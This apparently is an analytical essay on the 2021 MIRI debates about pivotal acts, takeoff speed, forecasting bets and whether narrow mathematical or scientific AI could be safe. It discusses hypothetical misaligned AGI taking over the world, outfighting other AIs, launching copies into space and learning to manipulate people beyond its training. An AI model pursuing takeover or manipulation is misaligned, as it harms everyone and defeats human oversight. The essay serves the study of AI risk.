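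Yudkowsky and Ngo were describing the same situation. If everyone refrained from building AGI, nobody would need to align it, and if alignment were quick and easy, it would matter much less who built it. Yudkowsky called the problem technical because he thought no plausible amount of cooperation would be enough. His case therefore depended on what governments could manage, which he and Ngo mostly didn't discuss in the first log.

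The participant next objected that nobody wants an unaligned AGI, except perhaps a few people who want to kill everyone. The participant argued that builders want the benefits of automated intelligence, so whoever has an aligned AGI could give them those benefits or use it to help stop them. Yudkowsky replied that nobody would be able to align a sufficiently powerful AGI in time. When pressed on what people want, he said that many of the current actors would be eager to build what he would call an unaligned AGI, because they thought it would be "super neat" or very profitable and did not expect it to destroy the world. This seems right as far as it goes, because a single holder who was wrong about the risk could scale the system up without wanting a catastrophe.

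Developers may have their own reasons to be careful, though. One critic of the pivotal-act view expected developers to pursue alignment more as systems grew stronger, partly because aligned systems would work better, but did not claim that this would be enough for safety. This incentive would help most with faults that show up in ordinary use, but Yudkowsky feared a fault that stays hidden until somebody makes the system more powerful.

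In a preface to the chat, Yudkowsky wrote that Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had reminded him before publication that gloom about coordination can be self-fulfilling, because people who think it is impossible won't try. Yudkowsky explained that his gloom was about what would happen once the technology had spread beyond the leading labs, and that some of the top people at DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to him the sort who would rather coordinate than destroy the world. He advised such people not to rule out joining Demis Hassabis, or whoever else was in the lead, and not to be "too picky". In his view, a world that ended a year later was still better than one that ended immediately. "Maybe the horse will sing," he added, referring to an old story in which a condemned man wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to sing.

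In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch also shared the worry that plans to burn GPUs encourage a race. If they do, the more people accept Yudkowsky's conclusion, the less time there is to act. Yudkowsky had seen part of this danger. One way he imagined everyone dying was that the first builders, afraid of an arms race, would push their system too far too early.

### Does it have to be one act?

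In MIRI's closing thread, a reader asked whether pivotal acts were necessary or just a convenient way to indicate how capable an AI has to be before its safety matters. A respondent, answering from a mental model of Yudkowsky, said he meant it literally: the first AGI systems must carry out a huge, disruptive action "or we're all dead". The respondent thought the easiest such acts Yudkowsky knew of required about as much capability as developing nanotechnology, or putting two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to their cells. If something much weaker would work, he would want everyone to switch to that. And if people could end the acute risk period before they got anywhere near AGI, they could leave most of the other questions until they had more time.

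Shah instead hoped that researchers would find a method for aligning AI that took few resources compared with making it more capable, that everyone would use it, and that regulation would deal with any holdouts. He expected Yudkowsky to say that this *was* a pivotal act, achieved through "magical low-cost alignment" that nobody would have in time. They would then be arguing about whether such a method was available, which Shah thought was the right argument to have. People who deferred to Yudkowsky tended to see no sudden, dramatic event in Shah's plan, conclude that it contained no pivotal act, and infer that everyone would die. One reader who felt heavily influenced by Yudkowsky objected that he didn't think like that. Shah considered a pivotal act strategically important if the phrase covered anything that ended the acute risk period, but he was not very interested in discrete, gameboard-flipping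 actions.

His distinction shows that the numbered premises support less than Yudkowsky's examples suggest. They imply that something has to end the acute risk period before AGI spreads too far. Concluding that this must be a single drastic act also requires believing either that no low-overhead alignment method will be found during the window or that some AGI holders would fail to use it.

Another participant asked Shah to imagine that almost everyone had well-behaved AGIs, but one secret military lab accidentally built a misaligned one. If the misaligned AGI could defeat all the others, everyone would have to comply perfectly forever, and a drastic act would again look like the only solution. Shah agreed that this mattered to him, though less than the difficulty of aligning very capable systems.

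Other readers debated this question. One cited experiments in which a program playing the board game Hex needed about twice its opponent's computing power to win two games out of three. If conflicts between AGIs were similar, governments that controlled most of the world's data centres would have the advantage over a lone rogue. Another reader replied that one AI could use nuclear weapons on the other, since nobody can build a shield stronger than the strongest weapon. The first reader answered that the United States and Russia share a planet despite having such weapons, because each could retaliate after being attacked. The response was that an AGI could launch copies of itself into space before starting a war, and might not care about anything on Earth that an enemy could threaten. They did not agree on how confident an AGI could be of winning, which was hard to settle with only a board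 game and the Cold War as evidence.

### What would count against the premises

All four premises are empirical, and some are much easier to test than others.

The claim that AGI becomes lethal when someone scales it up is the hardest to test, because nobody would survive to record a clear confirmation. Evidence against it could come earlier, for instance if AIs well beyond human ability gained little from more computing power. One reader of the chat on AGI interventions doubted that a superhuman AGI run by France, China or Facebook could take over the world unless it was "exceedingly superhuman". He argued that Russia has thousands of geniuses and an army, and probably couldn't take over the world. Someone replied that the conquistadors had taken over much larger populations, while fighting one another, by getting native allies to obey them.

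The window is easier to check, since anyone can measure how long rivals take to match a leading lab's results. A lead of five or ten years would count heavily against Yudkowsky's figures. Language models have so far fitted them fairly well. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and sixteen months later, in July 2024, Meta published a model of about the same standard for anyone to download. Yudkowsky had expected DeepMind to be first, rather than OpenAI, but his argument does not depend on which lab leads.

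If many actors held a dangerous AGI system for years and none of them scaled it up, that would count against the premise that somebody will. Nine countries have nuclear weapons and none has used one in war since 1945, which is somewhat encouraging. But their leaders know what the weapons do, whereas Yudkowsky was worried about people who don't believe AGI is dangerous. He suggested that national security officials might try to convince their foreign counterparts that stealing AGI code and running it was as bad as a full nuclear launch, but he wasn't sure this could be done in real life.

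A single counterexample would refute the claim that people can do nothing without AGI. Yudkowsky hedged this claim on 5 September, saying that no such act existed "so far as I can tell". A treaty that stopped AGI development everywhere would be a counterexample. The worldwide shutdown of large GPU clusters that he called for in 2023 would come close, if governments agreed to it and could make it last.

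## Would gradual AI progress remove the need for such an act?

In Yudkowsky's argument, whoever gets AGI first decides whether to perform a pivotal act during a short period when few others have it. Whether anyone will be in that position depends on how abrupt takeoff is, meaning the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. In a hard (abrupt) takeoff, one project becomes able to save or destroy the world before anybody else can respond. In a soft (gradual) takeoff, slightly weaker AIs, owned by many people, have already changed the world by the time the first AGI appears.

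The speed of AI progress affects both whether the first group with a powerful enough AI could carry out a pivotal act alone and whether it would need to. After a sudden jump in capability, no one else would have an AI strong enough to stop that group or help it. If progress is gradual, rivals a few months behind might be able to protect their chips, which would make it harder to melt all GPUs. Melting them might also be unnecessary, because those rivals could use their AIs to defend against a dangerous one and to work on aligning later ones. But they could do this only if their own AIs were aligned, which gradual progress does not guarantee.

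### How gradual is gradual?

Christiano argued for a soft takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which Yudkowsky answered live on 14 September 2021. According to MIRI's summary, Christiano thought researchers essentially already had the technology for AGI in systems like GPT-3 and needed to scale it up steadily over the coming decades.

The essay's proposed test of gradual progress is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year, compared with the usual 3 or 4 per cent. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5 per cent until everybody suddenly died.

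Gradual progress in this sense can still be very fast. Christiano expected AI's output to double about once a year while people did the research, then in six months, three months and so on once AI took over the research. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to only a year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 12 months). Physical limits would stop the halving at some point, but people could still have only a year or so to react, even if progress were smooth.

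On 21 September, Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky and Christiano were not so far apart on how long the passage from subhuman to superhuman AI would take. Yudkowsky had said it might take two hours or a couple of years, and Cotra said a couple of years was "basically what Paul believes". Christiano ruled out two hours. He argued that an AI that could improve itself to superintelligence in two hours would come after one that could do it in two years, so the slower one would already have done it. Yudkowsky agreed about the order, but not that the slower AI would arrive years earlier.

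Cotra then suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano really differed over how long an AI would take to reach superintelligence with no human help. A weak enough AI would never get there. As AI improved, Yudkowsky expected the time to go from "never" to something short, while Christiano expected it to go from "never" to something very long and then keep falling, so that for years human researchers would still be the faster route. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, two nearly identical programs could have completely different effects. Yudkowsky compared them to two nuclear piles. If each fission causes 0.999 further fissions on average, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it grows.

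### Why should early prototypes be weak?

Christiano thought large jumps happen where few people are working. Like Yudkowsky, he used DeepMind's Go programs as an example. He estimated that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and attributed this to how little anyone had spent on computer Go before. By the time of AGI, he expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI and found the easy improvements, so a newcomer with a clever idea would get only slightly ahead.

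Shulman added that past technology, including computer science, had depended on so many separate ideas that individual surprises mostly averaged out. He expected progress to accelerate wildly once AI improved its own hardware and software. But that acceleration would not require a sudden discovery, so a huge algorithmic leap at the same moment would be a "separate, additional miracle". This seems to me the better case for gradualism, since it allows for very fast progress at the end.

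AI Impacts, a research group, had looked for sudden leaps in such things as ship sizes, bridge lengths and the power of explosives, and had found few. Bensinger did not understand why these cases would bear on whether some undiscovered algorithm can do science as well as a person without enormous computing power, which he saw as a fact about computer science.

Cotra answered that the data showed how often someone leaps far ahead when many people are already trying hard to improve something. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was a leap in flying but did not lower the cost of travel, which the transport industry was trying to do. Christiano thought the kind of AI that could transform the world had already had the equivalent of that first flight, with small effects.

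Yudkowsky thought people could tell this story of gradual progress only afterwards. Nobody in 1900 could have predicted the Wright Flyer by studying the travel industry. Even if companies spent a trillion dollars on AI research, he said, the lethal system might still be "a weird prototype off to one side of that".

Bensinger's question weakens the historical argument, because someone who can study AI systems should learn more from them than from bridges. Cotra's answer still has some force, because a jump requires an important approach that nearly everyone has overlooked, and such an oversight becomes less likely as more people are paid to look.

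### Could AI improve smoothly while the world stays the same?

Yudkowsky's second argument for the same conclusion does not require a jump in the technology. He argued that the economy is slowed mostly by the need for permission. People could already design a vaccine in a day and then had to wait for regulators, so an AI that did it in an hour would change little. Weaker AIs could therefore improve for years without changing the world in which the first AGI is built. Cotra replied that large gains could come in industries that regulators and customers hardly see, such as chip design, manufacturing and logistics.

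He also thought that the builders of an almost sufficient AI would have a reason to hide it. If it could design nanofactories, but not ones good enough to save the world, demonstrating it would attract unwelcome attention and achieve nothing, so its operators would "bide their time". Gradual progress may therefore not provide a warning. A lab that accepts Yudkowsky's argument for a pivotal act should keep quiet about its second-best system, so the final step will look like a jump to everyone outside the lab.

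*Takeoff Speeds* argues that if an AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate everyone else, then a rival could have spent less money earlier on a weaker system, gained a large military advantage and used it to take the later builder's property. Yudkowsky objected that this assumes everybody can easily align the strongest AI they can build. If they can't, the weaker systems are no defence. He wrote that "EVERYONE STILL DIES" even if crude AI persuades voters to open their borders and allow more housing, and the world economy doubles in four years as a result.

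Christiano did not argue for or against pivotal acts in these September exchanges. The closest he came was saying that the atomic bomb marked "the outer limit of what looks plausible" for AI, a case where someone can spend $100 billion on a chance at a decisive advantage. He considered the danger from misaligned AI almost entirely separate from takeoff speed, though he thought a fast takeoff made advance preparation more useful. He thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that he would look at the situation near the end and think "oh no this is bad".

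Gradual progress would weaken the case for one actor doing everything alone, but something would still have to end the acute risk period. If alignment and defence both turned out to be difficult, a soft takeoff could be worse than a hard one, because more people would have dangerous systems and none of them could stop the rest.

### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept describing people like him as surprised by events, and offered to bet on almost anything. They had trouble finding something to bet on because both forecast the near future mainly by extending existing trends, and Yudkowsky said he knew little about the period before the end.

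In November 2021 they found one in the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Forecasts on Metaculus put the chance of AI meeting the challenge by 2025 at about 8 per cent. Yudkowsky put it at "at least 16%".

Under the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), an AI built before the contest had to be capable of winning gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, within the challenge's time limits and other conditions. Christiano put the probability of this below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 16. Christiano also put the probability of an AI solving the hardest problem, normally the sixth, below 4 per cent. Yudkowsky had rejected the challenge's requirement that the builders publish their AI beforehand, and said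 he was forecasting whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. This left some doubt about the deadline, and Christiano later discussed it on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores at that year's contest. Each company's system solved the first five of the six problems but not the last. One reader thought this did not quite meet the terms, but the market resolved to "yes" and Christiano confirmed it.

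Yudkowsky and Christiano had staked credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky had thought an AI winning gold twice as likely as Christiano had, so he earned one "bit" of credit, which is a factor of two. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because the 92 per cent probability he gave that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84.

Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, and that he would move somewhat less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems. But he also said that the forecast did not test his expectation of smooth progress in crowded fields, because few people had been working on automated theorem-proving. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* believed that most people in deep learning would have given a probability above 16 per cent, which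 suggests that one could win this bet without sharing Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence. DeepMind had also reached the silver-medal standard a year earlier. Going from silver to gold in a year is fast but not abrupt, so the result is better evidence about how soon powerful AI will come than about whether it will come suddenly.

### The record by late 2026

Yudkowsky and Christiano named other signs by which they could judge whose view of AI progress was right. Yudkowsky said that spending more than $50 billion on a single model would start to look like the world Christiano expected, and that spending $10 trillion would look very much like it. Nobody has publicly reported a single model that expensive, but the trend is in Christiano's direction. Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) that Alphabet alone planned up to $205 billion of capital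 spending in 2026, though its data centres serve customers as well as train models.

Christiano's confidence in competition was less justified in the chip market. He predicted that rivals would erode the large markup that Nvidia, the main maker of GPUs, charged for its chips, and that its shares would do worse than those of other AI companies. Instead, Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world and kept its high margins. It held off very rich competitors for years in the industry that supplies other AI companies.

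Coding tools are mixed evidence for gradual progress. Christiano guessed that Codex would soon earn under $10 million a year and that this would then double annually. At that rate, even $10 million in 2022 would grow to only $160 million in 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. The group also found that the length of coding task AI can handle, as measured by the evaluator METR, had kept growing rapidly along a trend. Income jumped once the tools became good enough to rely on, even though their ability had risen fairly steadily. Yudkowsky had said that if he had to bet on a jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated business like this one.

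The outcome of the forecast about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, favours Yudkowsky more clearly. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI would prove it before the world economy was growing by a sustained 7 per cent a year. Yudkowsky thought a proof without such growth would be more typical of his world, and in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* he wrote that he was "pretty fine" with AI proving it before the end. The proof came in November 2026, with world growth nowhere near 7 per cent. Christiano had said he would not find this very surprising, so it is only modest evidence against his view.

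Yudkowsky's forecasts about the last years before the world ends have not yet been resolved. If the AI agents of 2026 already count as roughly human-level, his five-year limit on that phase implies a world-destroying system by about 2031. He also suggested that the world might end before self-driving cars reached the mass market. Christiano replied that such cars would very likely be in wide use by then. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but self-driving cars are still some way from the mass market.

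Self-driving cars could stay rare for reasons other than regulation. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discussed the possibility that such products improve slowly because they have to fail on real roads before they can learn from the failures. *Self-driving car bets* raises the possibility that driving is as hard for AI as engineering or science, since evolution made people so good at perceiving and reacting quickly.

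The most direct evidence about takeoff comes from AI research itself. In September 2021 Christiano described a milestone at which people and AI together make AI progress twice as fast as before. He said the next doubling might take another six months and the one after that three. METR (November 2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. This estimate covers one company and one kind of task, while Christiano meant the whole field, but it looks a lot like the beginning of his sequence, with AI noticeably speeding up research before it takes over.

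Progress that has been gradual so far may not stay gradual. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines two constraints that could slow such an explosion. Researchers have limited computing power for experiments, and training a new model can take months. Both make a two-hour takeoff hard to imagine with present methods, but Forethought found plausible ways around them, such as making each experiment and training run more efficient. Outsiders might also have trouble seeing a change coming. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

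Gradual progress helps only people who can keep up with it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in 2026 that the world was in the early stages of a "singularity", meaning that science and technology were advancing faster than people could absorb the results. If he is right, the slightly weaker systems may arrive first but still leave people too little time to build defences with them.

On balance, the evidence supports Christiano's view of how AI improves, since large companies have mostly improved it by spending more and more on methods descended from GPT-3. Yudkowsky was closer on how little the wider economy would change first. The evidence also weighs somewhat against the idea that one group would at first have powerful AI to itself, because several companies have systems of similar strength and the best openly available models are only months behind. But Yudkowsky's central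 claim concerned a threshold beyond which an AI can improve itself without people, and both men could have expected smooth progress up to that threshold.

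## Could an AI limited to mathematics or science do enough?

Ngo thought people might not need to go past such a threshold, because an AI brilliant at a few things and poor at the rest could do enough for them. On 5 September 2021 he suggested that a system trained mainly to make predictions would lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. It could understand the world far better than people do and still be much less "agentic", a word he admitted was vague. Over two sessions he and Yudkowsky discussed a series of systems, from one that only proves theorems to one that designs molecular machines. Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger rose as they went, but he kept asking how anyone would use each system to save the world.

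### Theorems and patterns

Ngo first asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. He imagined training it with two programs, one that sets problems and one that tries to solve them, so that each forces the other to improve. He expected it to go far beyond human level without acquiring any goals about the outside world.

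Mathematics is a good place to try this because a computer can check a proof. The prover writes every step in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that each one follows from the rules. People can therefore accept the proof without trusting the AI or even understanding its argument.

Yudkowsky did not rule this out, but he knew of no pivotal act that consisted only of outputting a machine-readable proof. In his discussion with Ngo, he said that if someone could perform a pivotal act with an AI that only proved theorems, and did not have to explain them to people, this would "immediately trump everything else as the obvious line of research to pursue". About fifty minutes later, he repeated that he would switch to this research at once if a machine-readable proof were all the act required. He added that humanity would still not be safe, because he didn't know how to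 build the prover without killing everybody, though doing so seemed a lot easier than the alternatives.

To illustrate his concession, Yudkowsky imagined aliens who promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers. People could then try to build a "shallow mind" that had memorised an enormous number of proof patterns by playing against itself. It would understand mathematics less deeply than people do, but would make up for this with a wide memory and a long search. He was not sure it would work. Ngo said he was thinking of a stronger system that understood mathematics *more* deeply than people but understood nothing else, except perhaps a few sciences, and Yudkowsky's concession did not cover such a system.

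The aliens are in the story because proving a theorem does not stop a rival lab. A proof that some AI design is safe would come closest to being useful, but it would require a formal definition of "safe", which nobody knows how to write.

Ngo next suggested pattern recognition. He thought people pursued goals because of emotions and reward signals that evolution had built in deeply, and that an AI without these would be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns. Yudkowsky answered as before that a pivotal act needing only supreme pattern recognition, like one needing only mathematics, would instantly become the main direction of research.

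Ngo thought mathematics was much closer to pattern recognition than running a company is, because a chief executive needs long-term memory, motivation and coherence over long periods. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that human mathematics is full of goals because people prove one result in order to get to another. In his view, an AI mathematician could use a network like GPT-3 to recognise promising steps, but it would still need something like AlphaZero's search to decide where to go next. He thought this search might be powerful without being able to reflect on itself, so he found it plausible that a superhuman prover could have no wider goals.

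### Red cars and blue cars

For most other skills, Yudkowsky expected an AI that became good enough at one thing to be good at others nobody had asked for. He gave the example of a system trained to drive using only red cars. If it became very good at driving them, it would be able to drive blue cars too, because gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by making many small corrections, would find patterns for steering and braking that work whatever colour the car is.

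The builders could still try to make the system *refuse* to drive blue cars. But then it has the ability, and their safety depends on its refusal, so they still face the alignment problem. Yudkowsky granted that someone who knew enough could build a driver that really couldn't drive a blue car, but his claim was about the first successful red-car driver that training would find.

Yudkowsky's evidence was partly biological. The human brain has a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet people design cars. They also prove theorems with mental machinery that their ancestors used for chipping handaxes and dealing with one another. He therefore thought that if an AI learned to prove theorems in a sufficiently general way, its skill might carry over to making handaxes and manipulating people.

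The analogy makes his claim clear but gives little reason to believe it. Everyone already knows that driving a red car and driving a blue car are the same task, but Ngo doubted that proving a theorem and manipulating a person have as much in common. When he suggested going into the details, Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining them to anyone. He argued instead that people who don't know what two abilities share will predictably imagine them as more separate than they are. Ngo answered that there is an opposite bias, because people who don't know how different abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, so ignorance of the mechanisms does not favour either side. He gave the example of someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, who would be too quick to assume that anything that can see can also hear.

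He also thought theorem-proving would probably lead to dangerous generality later than other skills, especially in a design that kept the search separate from the pattern-recognising network. Profitable skills seemed much worse to him, and so did every skill he could think of that would save the world.

### What people evolved to do

Ngo thought that people were a misleading guide to AI because evolution had optimised human brains very little for science and a great deal for survival and competition within the tribe. In his view, an AI as good at science as Einstein should therefore be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky accepted this as literally true in a broad sense, but said that Ngo would overestimate the difference as long as he didn't know what the two had in common.

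One of Ngo's reasons was the "genomic bottleneck". Children inherit their parents' genes but not what their parents have learned, so each generation has to learn about the world from scratch. Ngo argued that this forced people to become good at unfamiliar tasks. Neural networks don't have this bottleneck, because developers can copy everything one version has learned into the next. People also evolved while having to move around and stay alive, whereas an AI can spend its entire training on mathematics. Yudkowsky agreed with both points, and Tallinn, who read the log the next day, said that the bottleneck was new to him.

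Ngo also cited GPT-3 as evidence, since it could do a variety of reasoning tasks but showed little sign of pursuing goals. He said he would have been significantly less optimistic if researchers had found that language models had to learn to act in complicated environments before they could learn to reason. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3's shallow patterns explained both its passivity and its lack of general intelligence. If so, GPT-3 is no guide to how a stronger system would behave.

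In his written case, Ngo applied similar reasoning to chimpanzees, whose brains are much like human ones. He thought people do so much better mainly because they have bigger brains, several small adaptations for learning from others, and a culture to learn from. He then imagined a species with only a chimpanzee's general intelligence, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to living in a forest, and claimed it would be superhuman at science. When Ngo and Yudkowsky exchanged comments on the document, Barnes objected to a related claim, that an AI trained only to answer questions would find acting in the world about as hard as chimpanzees find science. She thought predicting the world and influencing it had much more in common than chimpanzee society and science do. This is a good objection, since a scientist who can predict the result of each possible action needs little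 more to choose one.

Yudkowsky usually treats the gap between a village idiot and Einstein as tiny, because he thinks AI can go so far beyond both, but he thought it mattered for how clever an AI limited to mathematics or science could become before it was dangerous. If training on subjects like mathematics produced an AGI at the village idiot's level, he thought it would "proooobably not destroy the world". He was more worried about the Einstein level. On 8 September he gave John von Neumann as an example of a brilliant person who was not a narrow specialist. Von Neumann did important work in mathematics, physics and computing, helped develop the theory of rational choice, and had plenty of political opinions. Ngo replied that minds of roughly human ability, von Neumann's included, still have all sorts of oddities, so an early AGI might keep the limitations its builders wanted. One versatile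 man does not show that ability at that level has to be broad. Grigori Perelman, for example, proved the Poincaré conjecture in the early 2000s, but refused a million-dollar prize and withdrew from public life.

### Science, with and without experiments

Ngo had begun with theorems because they made a clear case, but he was more interested in AIs that solve scientific problems. Yudkowsky gave three reasons for thinking an AI that does science would be more dangerous than one that does mathematics. First, people would have to judge the results, because no program can check a scientific theory the way Lean checks a proof. Second, the AI would have to form hypotheses about the real world, and so would be modelling it. Third, for most kinds of science it would have to devise experiments, which means looking for actions whose results depend on which hypothesis is true.

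An AI can avoid the experiments if people collect its data. Ngo contrasted a file of results from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, with sound and video from a body that the AI controls. He thought he could train an AI scientist on something close to the collider data. Yudkowsky accepted that this would remove a dangerous part of the problem. He called it "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science", but said training might still produce an active scientist if that happened to be a simple internal solution. He repeated that no pivotal act used only this ability.

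Ngo thought that experiments might be acceptable too, because effects on the world are a matter of degree, and good science requires far less of them than running a company does. Yudkowsky said that the amount mattered less than what an AI needs in order to have any effect at all, just as asking the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine is hardly easier than asking for a hundred million. Nearly all the difficulty with vaccines lies in making the first one, but it is less clear that planning works the same way. A chess program plans many moves ahead, but only in chess, and Yudkowsky described an intermediate kind of AI that could reason about consequences only in one domain that its programmers had built in. Ngo's hope depended on being able to limit an AI's planning to a laboratory in the same way.

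Ngo thought that training could provide another kind of fence. If the training tasks gave no advantage to a long attention span, the resulting agent could be as forgetful as GPT-3 and lose track of its experiments after a week or so. Yudkowsky worried that its memory might extend well beyond what its training had required. Researchers had trained Transformer-XL, an earlier language model, on stretches of what he recalled as about 380 tokens (words or parts of words), and it had gone on to handle about 4,000. After that tenfold extension, he would not have been surprised by a hundredfold one, while Ngo would have been "a little surprised".

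### Is designing a nanomachine like folding a protein?

By 8 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky were discussing nanosystem design, the ability that Yudkowsky did think could save the world. He answered "Perhaps, but not by default" to the question of whether an AI could be good only at this, without also being superhuman at understanding and manipulating people. He considered an AI that built nanomachines the way a beaver builds dams, with specialised abilities and no general capacity to learn, but pointed out that no animal has evolved to smelt iron and make itself claws from it, although these would be useful. Ngo replied that some things, such as wheels that spin, are easy for engineers and very hard for evolution, so a limited AI might get much further if people filled in the steps it could not manage.

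Ngo then asked how designing nanotechnology differed from predicting the shape of a protein, which AlphaFold 2 could already do. Yudkowsky called the question "potentially cruxy". He said that if building protein factories that built nanofactories that built nanomachines required no new kind of thinking, people could "maybe just safely go do that using AlphaFold 3", which would be as safe as AlphaFold 2. But he thought the job did require different kinds of thinking, and that anyone with a specific idea of why nobody had an AI nanoengineer yet would see this.

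AlphaFold 2 was trained on well over a hundred thousand structures that laboratories had already measured, and each of its problems has a checkable answer. A designer of nanofactories has to decide what the parts should be, how they fit together and what to do when they fail, with no working nanofactories to learn from. DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 in 2024. It predicts how proteins combine with DNA, drugs and other molecules, which is very useful to biologists, but it does not plan a factory.

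Yudkowsky allowed that he might be wrong in a way that would help, and that a vast number of shallow patterns could perhaps add up to an AI nanoengineer that understood its task but never learned enough to grasp that the wider world contained people. He ranked this "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles", but warned against starting to believe in a particular miracle because one's model predicts death.

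Ngo proposed estimating the chance that the nanoengineer would begin to model people by asking how much extra reward this would earn it during training, compared with getting better at nanoengineering. If the answer was very little, training would not push it that way. Yudkowsky replied that people got nuclear power because the genes that helped with handaxes and scheming also turned out to be good for building reactors, even though reactors had not helped their ancestors to have children. Ngo said this happened only because people had to keep learning new goals in every generation, and the two then moved on. If Ngo was right, an AI trained without anything like the genomic bottleneck should stay narrower than people did, and researchers could test that on much weaker systems.

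### Shallow and deep thinking

Soares thought this question was close to the center of the dispute. In notes written on 12 September, he said that systems built from many shallow patterns would probably neither kill people nor save them, and that he spent almost no effort on aligning such systems. He expected a phase change when AIs began to make coherent plans, and expected the real difficulties to start there. He admitted that GPT-3 had surprised him and that he might be surprised again.

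When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed this on 4 October, Ngo asked what GPT-3's success implied about the theory. Yudkowsky called it some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who seemed to have made something like a prediction in advance. But it did not persuade Yudkowsky that enlarging the same design to 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times GPT-3's size, would give human-level performance.

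Ngo argued that it would be odd if narrow AI stopped improving at research somewhere between the level of the village idiot and that of Einstein. Both people have general intelligence and nearly the same brain, so an AI that surpassed the village idiot without general intelligence should be able to approach Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected that the limit of such systems was below the village idiot. Ngo called this a strong prediction, and they spent half an hour trying to test it by comparing GPT-3 with a person at the tenth percentile of intelligence.

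Ngo and Yudkowsky could not agree on a fair contest between a person and GPT-3. Ngo suggested giving the person an economics textbook for a month, then asking both about inflation and prices. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had learned from things like arguments on Reddit, so the person should study a thousand of those and practise writing more. He thought many such people, if well paid, could learn to beat GPT-3 at six-digit multiplication. When Ngo asked what share of people could win the textbook contest, Yudkowsky answered with a shrug. Ngo then imagined a later GPT that could hold its own against a professor of economics. Yudkowsky said it could do that without being able to do any science, as long as it had read the arguments somewhere.

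Yudkowsky did not think publication showed much either. He believed universities already produced many papers that rearranged scientific sentences without adding to knowledge, and he recalled that three MIT students had fooled publishers with computer-generated nonsense. As Ngo remarked, this position was not unreasonable, but it made tests harder to find. If fluent argument and well-reviewed papers don't count, an outsider has little to judge an AI by until it discovers something important.

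When asked which mental steps nanotechnology would need, Yudkowsky mentioned throwing away the generalisations behind one's earlier answers, finding new ways to represent a problem, and working out which questions to ask. An AI would have to do this in areas where it wasn't feasible to simulate a billion training examples. He wondered how anything that powerful could fail to notice itself or the people in the world.

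Ngo suggested that nanotechnology might be more like a car, which has thousands of parts that each do a specific job and only a few deep principles, and that the builders of early engines hardly needed those principles. Yudkowsky said that this was historically wrong and that steam engines did not work until people had the mathematics of heat. Ngo conceded the point too easily, because Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how much work heat can do. Measurements of heat helped James Watt make a better engine, though, so the example partly supports both of them.

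Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed more about AlphaFold. Ngo said that it must do only a small part of the work, since it could not come up with new abstract concepts. Yudkowsky replied, "yeeeessss, that is why DeepMind did not take over the world last year," and added that it couldn't have used such concepts either. Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but he expected people to get more out of narrow systems by combining them, such as by training one to simulate data for another. Yudkowsky answered that if there are too few examples to train the first system, there are also too few to train another to generate more.

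Near the end of this exchange, Ngo said that walking through the steps needed to invent nanotechnology made Yudkowsky's position "feel more compelling". He wasn't sure how much of this came from a general intuition that intelligence is magic. The exercise also moved him in the other direction, because if the last step was so hard, AGI was probably further away, and people would have more time to do interesting things with narrow AI first.

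### Mathematics in 2026

On 25 September 2021, Ngo wrote that he expected AIs to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research while remaining far from general. He added that Yudkowsky seemed not to expect this. Yudkowsky questioned this, replying that an AI might well prove the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, but he was not so comfortable with one that designed nanomachinery. He called these "legitimately different orders of problem" and thought it was no coincidence that only the second offered a route to a pivotal act.

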